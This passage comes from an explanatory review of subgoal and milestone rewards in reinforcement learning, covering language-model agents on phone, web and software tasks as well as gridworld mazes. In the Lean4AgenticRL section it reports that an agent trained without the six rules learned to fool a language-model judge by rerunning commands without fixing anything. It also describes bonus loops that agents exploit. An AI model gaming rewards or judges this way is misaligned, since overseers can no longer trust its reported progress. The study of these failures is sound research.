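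Even so, the method measures association, and Qian and colleagues point out that their comparison of branches doesn't estimate a causal effect. In one of their examples, an agent made two attempts to buy a shirt in kelly green, size x-small and youth fit, for less than $40. In one attempt it searched with the right price limit and succeeded, and in the other it searched for a price between $40 and $50 and failed. The milestone scores gave more credit to the search with the right limit, which the paper presents as a correction. But both searches listed the same shirt at $16.99, and the agent opened its page both times. In the failed attempt, it then bought the shirt without selecting the youth fit, which is a likelier reason for the failure than the search terms.

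### Detecting a milestone

Qian and colleagues use the simplest detector. Each milestone is a situation on the map, and the agent has reached it when the text it observes matches the milestone's text after some standardisation. This method makes few mistakes about where the agent is, but it can't distinguish two visits that look alike and follow different histories. The main risk is a poor choice of milestones.

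ADMIRE checks whether an action such as "tap the magnifying glass" fulfils a milestone such as "Search button clicked". It uses Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If the similarity between the action's description and the milestone exceeds 0.75, ADMIRE counts the milestone as reached. Zheng and colleagues labelled 500 pairs of descriptions and milestones by hand and found that this rule was right for 81.3% of them. GPT-4o was right for 85.4%, but took 780 seconds, compared with 11 for Sentence-BERT.

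So the detector is wrong about nearly one pair in five. It also compares only texts, and a description can differ from what happened on the screen. Zheng and colleagues give an example in the instructions they wrote for a rival method, in which GPT-4o judges each step from screenshots. In their example, the description refers to the "Add" button, but the tap lands on "delete". ADMIRE's text comparison would accept that step as a match for adding something.

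To reduce false matches, ADMIRE compares each action only with the next milestone on the list. This prevents the agent from receiving bonuses out of order, but a missed milestone then blocks all later bonuses. Suppose the detector recognises each of four milestones 80% of the time. If each bonus depends only on its own milestone, the agent receives the fourth bonus in 80% of the runs that reach the fourth milestone. If the milestones must be recognised in order, it receives that bonus in only 41% of those runs, because the detector must recognise all four.

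A milestone that the agent no longer needs has the same effect as a missed one. Zheng and colleagues counted how often an agent reached each of four milestones during training on a task where it had to delete a note. With a fixed list of milestones, the agent kept reaching the first two but rarely reached the others, because its route had changed. When GPT-4o kept revising the list, the agent kept reaching all four.

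In MiRA, a Gemini model checks after every step which subgoals are complete, so the 79% and 60% figures above reflect the checker's mistakes as well as badly chosen subgoals. A second model judges whether the whole task succeeded. According to Wang, Gooding and colleagues, it tends to accept an attempt that ends on the right page without verifying the answer. After training, the agent stopped on a wrong result in about 31% of its attempts. The researchers saw the same tendency in all their trained agents, so the subgoals were not the only cause.

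### Whether a milestone can pay twice

ADMIRE moves to the next milestone after each match, so the agent can match every milestone except the last only once. In the published pseudocode, the program stays at the last milestone after a match, so an agent that repeats the final action can match it again.

Failed attempts also receive a bonus at every step. The bonus is k/K, where K is the number of milestones on the list and k is the number the agent has reached so far, plus an extra amount when it matches a milestone. An agent that reaches one of four milestones and then taps aimlessly gets 0.25 for each further step. Zheng and colleagues found that removing this bonus from failed attempts, which leaves most of their steps with no reward, lowered performance more than any other change they tried.

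The weights normally keep failed attempts from earning more reward than successful ones. ADMIRE multiplies milestone rewards by at most 0.3, so a step in a failed attempt earns at most 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45, while every step in a successful attempt earns 1 for the outcome alone. Repeated matches of the last milestone would break this limit, because k could then exceed K. With four milestones, about twelve matches would give a step in a failed attempt as much reward as one in a successful attempt, and an attempt can last 20 steps. The paper's text defines k as the number of milestones reached, which would rule this out, so the actual program may differ from the pseudocode.

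In MileGPO, an action earns credit for bringing the agent closer to a milestone but loses nothing for taking it further away. An agent that leaves a milestone can therefore earn the credit again every time it comes back. This is less dangerous than the same rule would be for the soccer robot, because MileGPO doesn't add up the credit over an episode. It compares each action with other actions from the same situation, and also gives credit for being near the goal.

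MiRA rewards changes in a progress score instead of giving fixed bonuses. A neural network learns this score, which rises from 0 to 1 as the agent completes the subgoals in a successful attempt. At each step the agent receives 0.3 times the change in the score, so it loses reward when the score falls. An agent that loses progress and regains it gains no extra reward overall, and with discounting it loses slightly because the regained reward comes later. Without discounting, the total extra reward in an episode can't exceed 0.3, however many times the agent completes a subgoal.

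### What milestones add, and what bad ones cost

All three systems did better than training on the outcome alone, but the comparisons differ in quality.

| Study | Benchmark | Outcome reward only | With milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | AndroidWorld | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| Wang, Gooding and colleagues | WebArena-Lite | about 35% | 43.0% |
| Qian and colleagues | ALFWorld | 77.9% | 94.6% |
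| Qian and colleagues | WebShop | 71.4% | 78.6% |

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in real phone apps, so ADMIRE's gain of 4.3 points is five more tasks. The improvement of over 10 points given in the paper's summary is relative to the model before reinforcement learning. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on sites that imitate real kinds of websites, and the 35% figure is for MiRA with its progress score removed.

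The gaps on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, are harder to interpret because Qian and colleagues took the outcome-only results from another paper instead of running that training. A fairer comparison is with GraphGPO, an earlier method that MileGPO extends. GraphGPO uses no milestones and gives an action more credit the fewer steps remain to the goal on the map. When Qian and colleagues trained both methods under the same conditions, milestones raised the success rate from 91.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld and from 74.8% to 78.6% on WebShop. But the original GraphGPO result on WebShop was 78.7%, so MileGPO's gain there depends on which GraphGPO result one compares it with.

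MileGPO provides the best test of what poorly chosen milestones do. In one variant, Qian and colleagues kept all the candidates but weighted them equally and removed the check for progress. The success rate fell to 89.7% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, below the 91.5% and 74.8% that GraphGPO reached without any milestones. Weighting the candidates by score, still without the check for progress, gave 90.9% on ALFWorld and 77.2% on WebShop.

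This suggests that indiscriminate milestones can be worse than none, though the evidence is thin. The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so a difference of 1.8 points is between two and three tasks. The WebShop difference is smaller than the variation between repeated tests. Each method also had only one training run, so the repeated tests don't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

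Zheng and colleagues compared revised milestones with fixed ones written by people. The revised milestones did better on AndroidWorld (44.0% against 41.4%), but the fixed ones did better on MobileMiniWob++ (63.0% against 61.1%), a set of smaller web tasks not used in training. Revising the milestones clearly affected how often the agent earned them, but the effect on success was much less clear.

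For MiRA, Wang, Gooding and colleagues varied the strength of the progress reward while keeping the subgoals and their detector the same. On a separate set of tasks, the success rate rose from 30.9% with no progress reward to 36.4% at a strength of 0.3. It fell to 28.5% at 0.5 and 25.5% at 0.8, both lower than with no progress reward. The researchers conclude that the agent had begun to pursue subgoal progress at the expense of the task.

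### Checks that can only subtract

Some milestones describe a way of working rather than a place to reach. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to repair software and carry out command-line tasks. The agent writes a plan, and a language model divides it into stages, each with conditions that should hold when it ends. Code checks the simple conditions, and a language model judges those that need interpretation. The agent receives a reward for each stage that meets its conditions and a penalty for each that does not.

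One possible condition for a bonus is that the agent makes repeated attempts to fix a fault and try again. This is reasonable, because repairing software often takes several rounds. But Wang, Friedland and colleagues point out that an agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. A flag that prevents repeat bonuses wouldn't help, since the agent needs only one false report.

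Their remedy is a set of six rules that code applies to every step. The rules penalise:

- running the same command a third time in a row;
- commands that do nothing or only wait;
- shell commands that only print fixed text;
- scripts that only print fixed text;
- steps before the last one that contain no action;
- running a command again within a stage when the agent has changed nothing since.

A step that breaks a rule gets a reward of −1 or less. A step that obeys every rule gets nothing extra, so the agent can't collect reward by obeying the rules over and over.

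To test the rules, Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a model with and without them and tested it on 500 real software problems. The model solved 44.0% before training, 56.0% after training with the rules, and 49.4% after training without them. Without the rules, it repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training and filled its working memory with commands that only printed text or reread files. With the rules, this behaviour almost disappeared.

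The rules catch repetition that code can recognise, but an agent could follow them and still do equally useless work, for example by editing a comment between two test runs so that something has technically changed. The rules can also penalise sensible behaviour, such as running a command that waits for a server to start.

The size of the penalty leaves another gap. Every step starts with +1 if the whole attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. The result of the stage then adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one:

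| | Stage passes | Stage passes, step breaks a rule | Stage fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Attempt fails | −0.8 | −1 | −1.2 |

Breaking a rule always reduces the reward in a successful attempt, but in a failed one, a step that breaks a rule and helps to deceive the judge gets −1, which is higher than the −1.2 for an honest step in a stage that fails. Training can therefore still favour deception on a task where every attempt fails. The near absence of repeated commands suggests that this mattered little in practice, at least for the patterns the rules cover.

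The system is named after Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Lean can verify that a stage's conditions follow from a set of individual findings, but language models still write the conditions, divide the agent's work into stages and supply many of the findings. Wang, Friedland and colleagues had another model audit 1,200 training attempts. It found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the assignments to stages and 4.8% of the stage rewards. The most common cause of a wrong reward was a record too long for the judge to read at once.

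These are averages over the attempts the agent happened to make, and they can understate the problem for the same reason as in extremal and adversarial Goodhart. A judge that is wrong about 5% of ordinary stages may be wrong far more often about stages where the agent has learned to fool it. In the experiment without the six rules, the agent learned to fool the judge within 30 training steps.

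## Detours: faster learning against the shortest path

A subgoal bonus can lengthen the agent's route even when the event is useful and the detector never makes a mistake. In the detour example, a key bonus of 0.2 doubled the journey to the goal. That calculation compared finished policies, so it left out the purpose of the bonus, which is to help the agent learn sooner. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) study subgoals that the agent can visit only once per episode. They examine how much computation it takes to find a route to the goal and whether that route is the shortest.

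### How far a reward has to travel

They measure computation in rounds of *value iteration*, a standard method for working out a policy when the whole environment is known. The *value* of a state is the discounted reward that the agent can still collect from there. Value iteration starts with a value of 0 everywhere, and each round updates all states at once:

new value of a state = the largest, over all actions, of (reward for the action + γ × old value of the next state)

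A *greedy* policy always takes the action with the largest sum in the brackets.

Suppose the only reward is B, for reaching the goal. The first round gives the value B to every square one step from the goal, the second gives γB to the squares two steps away, and each later round reaches one step further. If the start is eight steps from the goal, its value stays at 0 until the eighth round, when it becomes γ⁷B. The exponent is 7 because Zhai and colleagues don't discount the reward for the first step, which makes no difference when comparing routes. Without subgoals, learning therefore takes only as many rounds as there are steps from the start to the goal, and the greedy route is the shortest.

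A learning agent has no map of its environment, so it must find rewards by exploring. Value iteration involves no exploration and measures only how far information about a reward has to spread.

### When every route passes the same subgoals

In what Zhai and colleagues call the single-path case, every route to the goal passes through all the subgoals in the same order, and each subgoal gives the same bonus. The state records what the agent has done, so the agent can't return to a subgoal. Once it holds the key, it can't get back to a state in which the key is still on the floor. This has the same effect as including the flag in the state.

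Values now spread from every subgoal at once, and the agent only needs to reach the next one. The number of rounds falls from the whole distance to the longest gap between neighbouring subgoals, counting the start and the goal, so an extra subgoal helps only if it shortens that gap. In a 4×4 grid with walls and two subgoals, the number falls from 8 to 3. Two subgoals can't reduce it further on an eight-step route, because they divide the route into three gaps, at least one of which must be 3 steps or longer.

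The greedy route is still the shortest. Every route collects the same rewards, so the agent can raise its return only by collecting them sooner.

The proof treats each subgoal as a single state, but a real subgoal event often covers several. In DoorKey, for example, the agent can pick up the key from different sides, and the side it reaches first may leave it facing the wrong way. With γ = 0.99, a key bonus of 0.2 and a goal reward of 1 about 20 steps away, reaching the goal one step later lowers the discounted return as much as picking up the key four or five steps sooner raises it. The agent might therefore take a slightly longer route to the goal if that route reaches the key much sooner.

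### When routes pass different subgoals

In the multi-path case, every route passes at least some minimum number of subgoals, but different routes pass different ones. Zhai and colleagues consider this case much more common in practice. Here the agent can fail to take the shortest route for two reasons, and more training fixes only one of them.

Temporary detours occur because the value of nearby rewards spreads first. In one of the paper's grids, a chain of closely spaced subgoals leads to the goal by a roundabout route. After one or two rounds, the greedy policy already reaches the goal by following this chain, but the goal's own value hasn't yet spread far enough for the policy to find the shorter route. More rounds correct this if the goal's reward is large enough compared with the subgoals' rewards.

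If it doesn't, the detour is permanent, because the longer route has the higher shaped return, by the same comparison of discounted sums as in the detour example. Further training makes the agent more likely to take it.

#### How much the goal has to pay

Zhai and colleagues prove a condition under which the agent goes straight to the goal. Suppose the goal is d steps away and the nearest subgoal is e steps away, and the agent can reach either without passing another subgoal. Subgoals are at least h steps from each other and from the goal. The bonus is 1 and the goal reward is m.

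Going straight to the goal is worth γ^(d−1)m. The proof compares this with the best that any layout could offer an agent that goes to the subgoal first. If m is large, the best continuation is to reach the goal h steps later, for a total of γ^(e−1)(1 + γʰm). If m is small, it is better to keep collecting subgoals, one every h steps, and an endless chain of them would be worth γ^(e−1) ÷ (1 − γʰ). The two are equal when m = 1 ÷ (1 − γʰ). The direct route is certain to win if

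d − e < log(m ÷ (1 + γʰm)) ÷ log(1/γ), when m is at least 1 ÷ (1 − γʰ), or

d − e < log((1 − γʰ)m) ÷ log(1/γ), when m is smaller.

The proof also requires d − e to be less than h − 1.

With γ = 0.9 and subgoals at least 5 steps apart, γʰ is 0.59 and the changeover comes at m = 2.44. If the goal's reward is 10 times a subgoal's bonus, the first formula gives 3.5, so the agent goes straight to the goal when the goal is up to 3 steps farther away than the nearest subgoal.

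For example, suppose the nearest subgoal is 4 steps away and the goal is 5 steps beyond it. The route through the subgoal takes 9 steps and is worth 0.729 × (1 + 5.90) = 5.03. The agent would take a direct route of 7 steps, which is worth 5.31, but if the direct route takes 8 steps, it is worth 4.78 and the agent goes through the subgoal instead.

That detour wastes one step, but a smaller goal reward can cause much longer ones. If the goal reward is only twice the subgoal bonus, the second formula gives −1.9, so the goal has to be about 2 steps nearer than the subgoal. Suppose the goal is 3 steps away. The direct route is then worth 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. Another route passes subgoals at steps 4 and 9 and reaches the goal at step 14. It is worth 0.729 + 0.430 + 0.508 = 1.67, so the agent takes the 14-step route instead of the 3-step one.

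The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Most layouts have no endless chain of subgoals, and the agent may go straight to the goal from farther away than the formulas guarantee. The theorem also assumes that actions never fail, all bonuses are equal and no reward is negative.

#### A gap in the theory

A companion theorem covers states from which the agent can't reach the goal without passing another subgoal, and gives conditions under which the greedy policy goes to the nearest one. Zhai and colleagues use this result to explain the faster learning in the multi-path case. When γ + γʰ is at most 1, the goal reward must be less than 1 ÷ (1 − γʰ) times the bonus. The theorem also gives a range of goal rewards for γ + γʰ above 1, but the printed range is empty because its lower end exceeds its upper end exactly when γ + γʰ is above 1.

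This leaves only a narrow range of cases. With γ = 0.9, subgoals must be at least 22 steps apart, and at 22 steps the goal's reward can be at most 1.11 times a subgoal's. With γ = 0.99, they must be at least 459 steps apart. For the closely spaced subgoals that designers normally use, the claim that multi-path bonuses speed up learning therefore depends on experiments.

#### Routes the designer left out

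*Reward machines* have a similar limitation. A reward machine represents a task as a diagram of phases, tracks which ones the agent has completed, and gives rewards accordingly. As *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) explains, the best policy for the machine may not be the best for the task unless the machine includes every way of completing the task. If a designer makes collecting the key a compulsory phase when the agent can reach the goal without it, the machine leaves out the direct route.

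### Pac-Man: food and survival

Zhai and colleagues first tried different rewards on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost, which always took the shortest path to the player. The agent won by eating every food pellet before the ghost caught it. The reward was 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The researchers varied the reward for each pellet, and in one version also added a reward of 1 for every step the agent survived. They trained the agent with *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action in each state from the agent's own experience. Each win rate comes from ten runs with 100 test games each.

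| Training episodes | Food 0 | Food 1 | Food 10 | Food 1, survival 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 33.0% | 57.8% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 78.0% | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 89.5% | 92.6% | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 2,500 | 96.0% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 12.9% |

The food rewards saved the agent several hundred episodes but made little difference to its final win rate. Larger food rewards sped up early learning, and even a reward per pellet as large as the reward for winning did no visible harm.

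Such a large bonus is unusually safe in Pac-Man. The task has multiple paths because the agent can eat the pellets in any order, but it must eat each one exactly once to win. Every winning game therefore earns the same total food reward before discounting. The experiment measured only wins, so we can't tell from it whether the agent took longer to clear the maze.

The survival reward is a per-step bonus, and it nearly stopped the agent from winning. Zhai and colleagues report that the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and eventually got caught. With γ = 0.9, which they used for their grid experiments, surviving forever would be worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, as much as winning. Winning also ends the game, so the agent stops receiving the survival reward.

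### Four doors and a route twice as long

To test route length, Zhai and colleagues built their own mazes in MiniGrid. The agent saw the whole maze, and it could not drop a key after picking it up or relock a door. It could therefore earn each bonus only once, and it could tell from the maze which ones it had already received.

Bonuses made learning much faster. In a maze with a single path, the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 1 for each marked square along the way. After 36 episodes of Q-learning, all 100 agents trained with the bonuses reached the goal, compared with 10 of 100 trained on the goal reward alone. In a maze with three routes, each blocked by locked doors, the agent received a bonus of 2 for every key and every door. All 100 agents trained with the bonuses succeeded after 80 episodes. Of the 100 trained without bonuses, 10 succeeded after 80 episodes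 and 74 after 160. Three neural-network methods, including PPO, also learned faster with the bonuses.

The researchers tested whether the agents found the shortest path in a maze with four doors and three routes. Each key and each door again gave a bonus of 2. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. The longest had at least three doors, so agents could collect more bonuses there. One group of agents trained with a goal reward of 10 and another with a goal reward of 1,000.

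| Training episodes | Goal 10: steps | Goal 10: bonuses | Goal 1,000: steps | Goal 1,000: bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| 350 | 22.7 | 11.1 | 20.9 | 10.1 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 11.2 | 19.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 5.5 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 4.5 |

Both kinds of detour appear in these averages. The agents with the large goal reward learned a long route first. They all reached the goal after 150 episodes, but needed about 20 times as much training to settle close to the shortest route. The agents with the small goal reward never found the shortest route. Their route became slightly longer between 350 and 3,150 episodes, as they learned to collect the last of the bonuses.

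The success rate was 99% or 100% for both groups from 150 episodes on, so it doesn't show that one group ended up taking twice as many steps as the other.

The discounted sums explain the difference. With γ = 0.9 and a goal reward of 10, arriving after 24 steps instead of 12 lowers the discounted goal reward by 2.25. The longest route earns about 8 more in bonuses than the shortest, which can exceed 2.25 even after discounting. With a goal reward of 1,000, the same delay lowers the discounted goal reward by 225, which the bonuses for keys and doors in the maze cannot make up.

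Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, so raising the goal reward from 10 to 1,000 has the same effect on the best route as cutting the bonus from 2 to 0.02. The bonus that caused the permanent detour was a fifth of the goal reward, the same proportion as the typical DoorKey bonus of 0.2. A bonus of that relative size does much less harm in DoorKey because every route to the goal goes through both the key and the door.

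The detour's harm depends on how heavily the reward penalizes extra steps. Under the discounted goal reward used in training, the 24-step route is worth 72% less than the 12-step route. Under MiniGrid's usual formula, with the 324-step limit that applied here, the 24-step route would score 0.93 and the 12-step route 0.97.

### Subgoals the agent may skip

In *Accelerating reinforcement learning on a robot by using subgoals*, van Vliet, Caarls and colleagues trained a robot leg at Delft University of Technology to step onto a platform. The reward was 100 for completing the step and −3.75 for each moment that passed. The subgoals were small areas that the toe had to reach on the way, and most of them probably lay off the best path.

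In the simplest version, an extra state variable recorded which subgoal came next. More subgoals made early learning slightly faster, but the leg ended up needing many more time steps to complete the task. The researchers then let the leg pursue each subgoal only within that subgoal's own region. With two subgoals, this restriction halved the time before performance improved sharply, but the final movement was hardly better.

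Letting the leg abandon a subgoal before reaching it helped much more. The researchers phased this in during training, so the leg first learned to reach the subgoals and then to cut the corners between them. It ended up performing almost as well as a leg trained without subgoals. The position of the subgoals still mattered. When the researchers tried a single subgoal in different positions, the two farthest from the best path gave the worst final performance.

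The leg had to pass through these subgoals unless it was allowed to skip them. With a one-time bonus, the agent can always skip a subgoal, but it misses the bonus if it does. Shrinking the bonus late in training would have much the same effect as allowing the leg to skip, because the agent would give up less reward by skipping.

Subgoal rewards can also shorten routes, because agents trained only on success take detours too. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an ALFWorld task that required putting two bars of soap in the garbage can. An agent trained with a baseline method, GiGPO, first threw away a soap *bottle*, then found the bars, and finished in 14 actions. An agent that earned credit only for progress with the requested objects finished in 9. This is a single example, and part of the difference came from a later wrong turn.

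In the software engineering training runs in *SWE-MILE* (2026), attempts grew longer under every reward the researchers tried, mainly because difficult tasks made up a growing share of the training. Attempts grew most when the agent was rewarded only for the outcome, and more slowly when it also received credit for milestones. The milestone credit was potential-based, a form designed to leave the best policy unchanged, so the result doesn't show that ordinary one-time bonuses would keep attempts short.

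### Raising the reward towards the goal

Zhai and colleagues gave every subgoal the same bonus. The common advice to make bonuses larger as the agent gets closer to the goal comes partly from an experiment in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022). The agent started at the left end of a row of 60 states, could move left or right, and had to reach the right end. It learned by Q-learning with γ = 0.95, and the researchers counted how often the action it rated highest was the correct one.

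The plain design gave −1 for every ordinary state and +1 for the goal. A second design made every third state a subgoal, 19 in all, and gave −0.7 there instead of −1. The agent learned more slowly with these equal subgoal rewards than with no subgoals. In a third design, an optimisation program set a separate reward for each subgoal, with higher rewards closer to the goal. The agent learned faster with this design than with either of the others.

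Sowerby and colleagues attribute the advantage of rising rewards partly to discounting, and compare these rewards to an annual pay rise. They also calculate how low the discount factor can go before the correct policy is no longer clearly the best. The limit is 0.82 with rising rewards, 0.92 with the plain design, and 0.951 with equal subgoal rewards. The agent used 0.95, slightly below the limit for equal subgoal rewards.

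The equal rewards did so badly at least partly because the subgoals were ordinary states without flags, so the agent could return to one and receive the milder penalty again. It could be on a subgoal every second step by stepping back and forth, but only every third step by moving towards the goal. From the first subgoal, walking to the goal is worth −16.82, and going back and forth forever is worth −16.92. The difference is so small that a slight error in the agent's estimates can reverse the choice. If the subgoals had given −0.6 instead of −0.7, going back and forth would have been the better policy.

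Rising rewards help here because the next subgoal is always worth more than the previous one. Flags that record which bonuses the agent has collected remove the loop directly. The row of states would then be a single-path task, in which equal bonuses preserve the shortest route and cut value iteration from 59 rounds to 3. The experiment is therefore good evidence against equal rewards that the agent can collect again, but weak evidence against equal one-time bonuses.

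Discounting is still a reason to make later one-time bonuses larger. With γ = 0.99 and subgoals 20 steps apart, each bonus must be 1.22 times the one before it to be worth the same at the start of the episode. But larger late bonuses also increase the sum of the bonuses, and therefore the maximum true return the agent can lose. They can also lead the agent away from a goal that is already close.

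Some designers give larger bonuses for later subgoals. A version of DoorKey in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) gives 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for unlocking the door, along with small rewards for moving towards the next subgoal and equal penalties for moving away. Zhai and colleagues cite the rewards for an agent that played the team video game Dota 2, where destroying an enemy tower earned 2.25 in the first tier, 3 in the second and 4.5 in the third, but only 2.25 in the fourth. Destroying a barracks earned 6, more than the 5 for winning the game.

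#### A later test with tiers

*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea of rising rewards into a general rule. The designer sorts all states into tiers, from worst to best, and the agent receives the reward of its current tier at every step. No reward is positive, so the agent gains nothing by looping within a tier and delaying the goal. Each tier's reward must be lower than the reward of the next tier up divided by 1 − γ, which makes a single step in one tier worse than staying in the next forever.

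They tested the rule in the gridworld of Ng and colleagues, where the agent must visit four points in order, and assigned a tier to each number of points visited. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for a step is a small amount δ after the fourth point and 11,111δ before the first. The agent learned faster than with a fixed penalty of −1 per step. It also learned faster in DoorKey, where the tiers depended on whether the agent had the key and had opened the door.

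More tiers usually helped, but in FourRooms five tiers worked best, and each further increase slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to rounding. They scaled all rewards to between −1 and 0, which left the rewards of the upper tiers so close to zero that the learning program could hardly distinguish them.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting policy moves to higher tiers as fast as possible. This also leads the agent quickly to the goal in a single-path task, but it can guarantee a detour in a multi-path task. Suppose the designer of the earlier detour example puts all states with the key in a higher tier than those without it. With γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is 1 with the key and just over 100 without it. The total discounted penalty is then about 1,821 for the direct route of 20 steps and about 980 for the 40-step route by way of the key. It is about 1,047 for picking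 up the key and never reaching the goal, so the agent would prefer even that to the direct route.

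## What the agent keeps when an episode ends

A detour delays the agent, but the agent still reaches the goal. A bonus can also make the agent fail more often. An agent normally keeps its bonuses when an episode ends in failure, so collecting one can increase its total reward even if this lowers its chance of success.

Suppose route A earns an extra bonus b and reaches the goal 10% of the time, while route B earns no extra bonus and reaches the goal 50% of the time. With a goal reward of 1 and no discounting, the expected shaped return is 0.1 + b for route A and 0.5 for route B. The agent therefore prefers route A once b exceeds 0.4, which lowers its success rate from 50% to 10%.

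A single key bonus of 0.2 is too small to cause this, but three such bonuses along route A add up to 0.6. With discounting, a smaller bonus is enough. If γ = 0.99 and the agent receives the bonus at the start and the goal reward 100 steps later, the goal is worth only 0.366. Route B's advantage shrinks to 0.4 × 0.366 = 0.146, which is less than one key bonus.

A designer can reduce the problem by keeping the bonuses small or by subtracting them from the last reward of the episode. But withholding them from failed episodes would defeat their purpose early in training, when nearly every episode fails.

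An experiment by Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, shows how much an agent can depend on rewards from failed episodes. The agent had to cross a grid along an invisible path within 128 steps. A step off the path sent it back to the start and, in one version, carried a penalty of 1/128. Without a bonus, agents in this version learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out, and they never reached the goal in 20 million steps of training. With a bonus for unfamiliar observations, the agents whose first successes the researchers list all reached the goal within 10,000 steps. The best of them eventually succeeded in almost 60% of episodes. They stepped off the path about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of about 0.05.

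### Restarting to collect the bonus again

Because the flag resets between episodes, an agent can earn the bonus again by starting a new one. Whether this is a good strategy depends on what training maximises.

Most training maximises the return of each episode separately. A bonus collected after a restart counts towards the next episode's return, so it gives the agent no reason to end the current one. An agent that picks up the key and deliberately ends the episode gets 0.2, while one that carries on keeps the 0.2 and may also reach the goal.

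If training maximises reward per step across restarts, the agent can earn more by restarting than by finishing the task. Suppose the key gives a bonus of 0.2 and the goal gives a reward of 1. The agent can pick up the key and end the episode in 10 steps, or pick it up and reach the goal in 100. The first plan earns 0.02 per step and the second earns 0.012, so the agent does better by never going to the goal. Finishing would earn more per step only if the bonus were below about 0.11.

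Discounting doesn't remove the problem if the return includes rewards from after each restart. With γ = 0.99, restarting every 10 steps gives a discounted return of 1.89, compared with 0.86 for finishing every time. This is the same kind of loop as opening and closing the DoorKey door, except that each round is a whole episode.

The agent also needs a quick way to end an episode. DoorKey doesn't have one, but in many video games the agent can get its character killed.

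*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) combines novelty rewards that continue across episodes with game rewards that stop at the end of each one. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained only on novelty explored more when their return continued past "game over". A return that stops there can make an agent too cautious, because it treats dying as the loss of all future reward, when the agent would only have to replay the beginning. The paper doesn't carry over the game's own rewards, because an agent could then find a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

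In such a scheme, a subgoal bonus should be treated like the game rewards, because it becomes available again after every restart. The novelty reward is safer to carry over because it shrinks as the agent gets used to a place. The restart problem can also come from a programming error. If the training program doesn't register where an episode ends, it treats the next episode's rewards as consequences of the current episode's last action.

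### First time in this episode, or first time in all of training

A one-time bonus can be given once per episode or once in all of training. If the program never clears the flag, the agent gets only one bonus in total, which is too little to learn from. Researchers therefore often use a bonus that shrinks each time the event happens, such as 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has happened across all episodes. After 10,000 occurrences, this bonus is a hundredth of its original size.

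At the end of training, a per-episode bonus still counts in full towards the shaped return that the agent is maximising. A lifetime bonus has mostly faded by then, so the agent is maximising something close to the true return.

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two kinds in MiniHack, a set of small worlds based on the game NetHack. In one test, the agent had to cross several rooms without touching walls of lava, which ended the episode. It received a bonus for visiting positions, either 1 for the first visit in an episode or 1/√N over all of training. The researchers varied how many different maps the agent trained on, and averaged the reward over five runs:

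| Maps in training | Lifetime bonus | Per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Without any bonus, agents scored close to 0. The lifetime bonus failed on many maps because it ran out in places the agent still needed to visit. After the agent had visited the top left corner on several maps, it had little reason to return, even if the next map had its goal in that corner.

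The per-episode bonus has the opposite weakness. Suppose only one of several equally long corridors leads to the goal, and the agent has time to walk down just one per episode. Every corridor offers the same per-episode bonus, so the agent can keep choosing the same dead end. A lifetime bonus runs out in that corridor, and the agent moves on to another. On a single fixed MiniHack map with many dead ends, agents averaged 0.96 with the lifetime bonus and 0.10 with the per-episode bonus.

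In a third test, which is closer to subgoal bonuses, the agent earned the bonus for messages that the game displayed, such as one announcing a key at its feet, instead of for positions. The map was still new in every episode, but this time the lifetime bonus worked well. It gave 0.97 in a world with a key and a locked door, compared with 0.89 for the per-episode bonus, and 0.99 in the lava rooms, compared with 0.59, although the per-episode runs in the lava rooms varied widely. "The door opens" is a sign of progress on every map, so an agent that has learned to open doors no longer needs a bonus for it. This suggests that a designer can often let a subgoal bonus fade over training, as long as the event means the same thing in every episode.

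Henaff and colleagues also tracked the size of both bonuses during training, using more elaborate versions that don't rely on counting. The lifetime bonus started high, dropped quickly and then kept falling slowly. The per-episode bonus fell at first, rose as the agent learned to collect it, and fell again when the agent began to earn the real reward. So if a designer adds the two, the per-episode bonus comes to dominate. In tests on 16 tasks, adding a lifetime bonus brought no meaningful improvement over the per-episode bonus alone, but multiplying the per-episode bonus by either of two lifetime bonuses raised the median score considerably. With multiplication, the agent would get a subgoal bonus at most once per episode, and the amount would shrink over training.

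#### When the bonus is no longer needed

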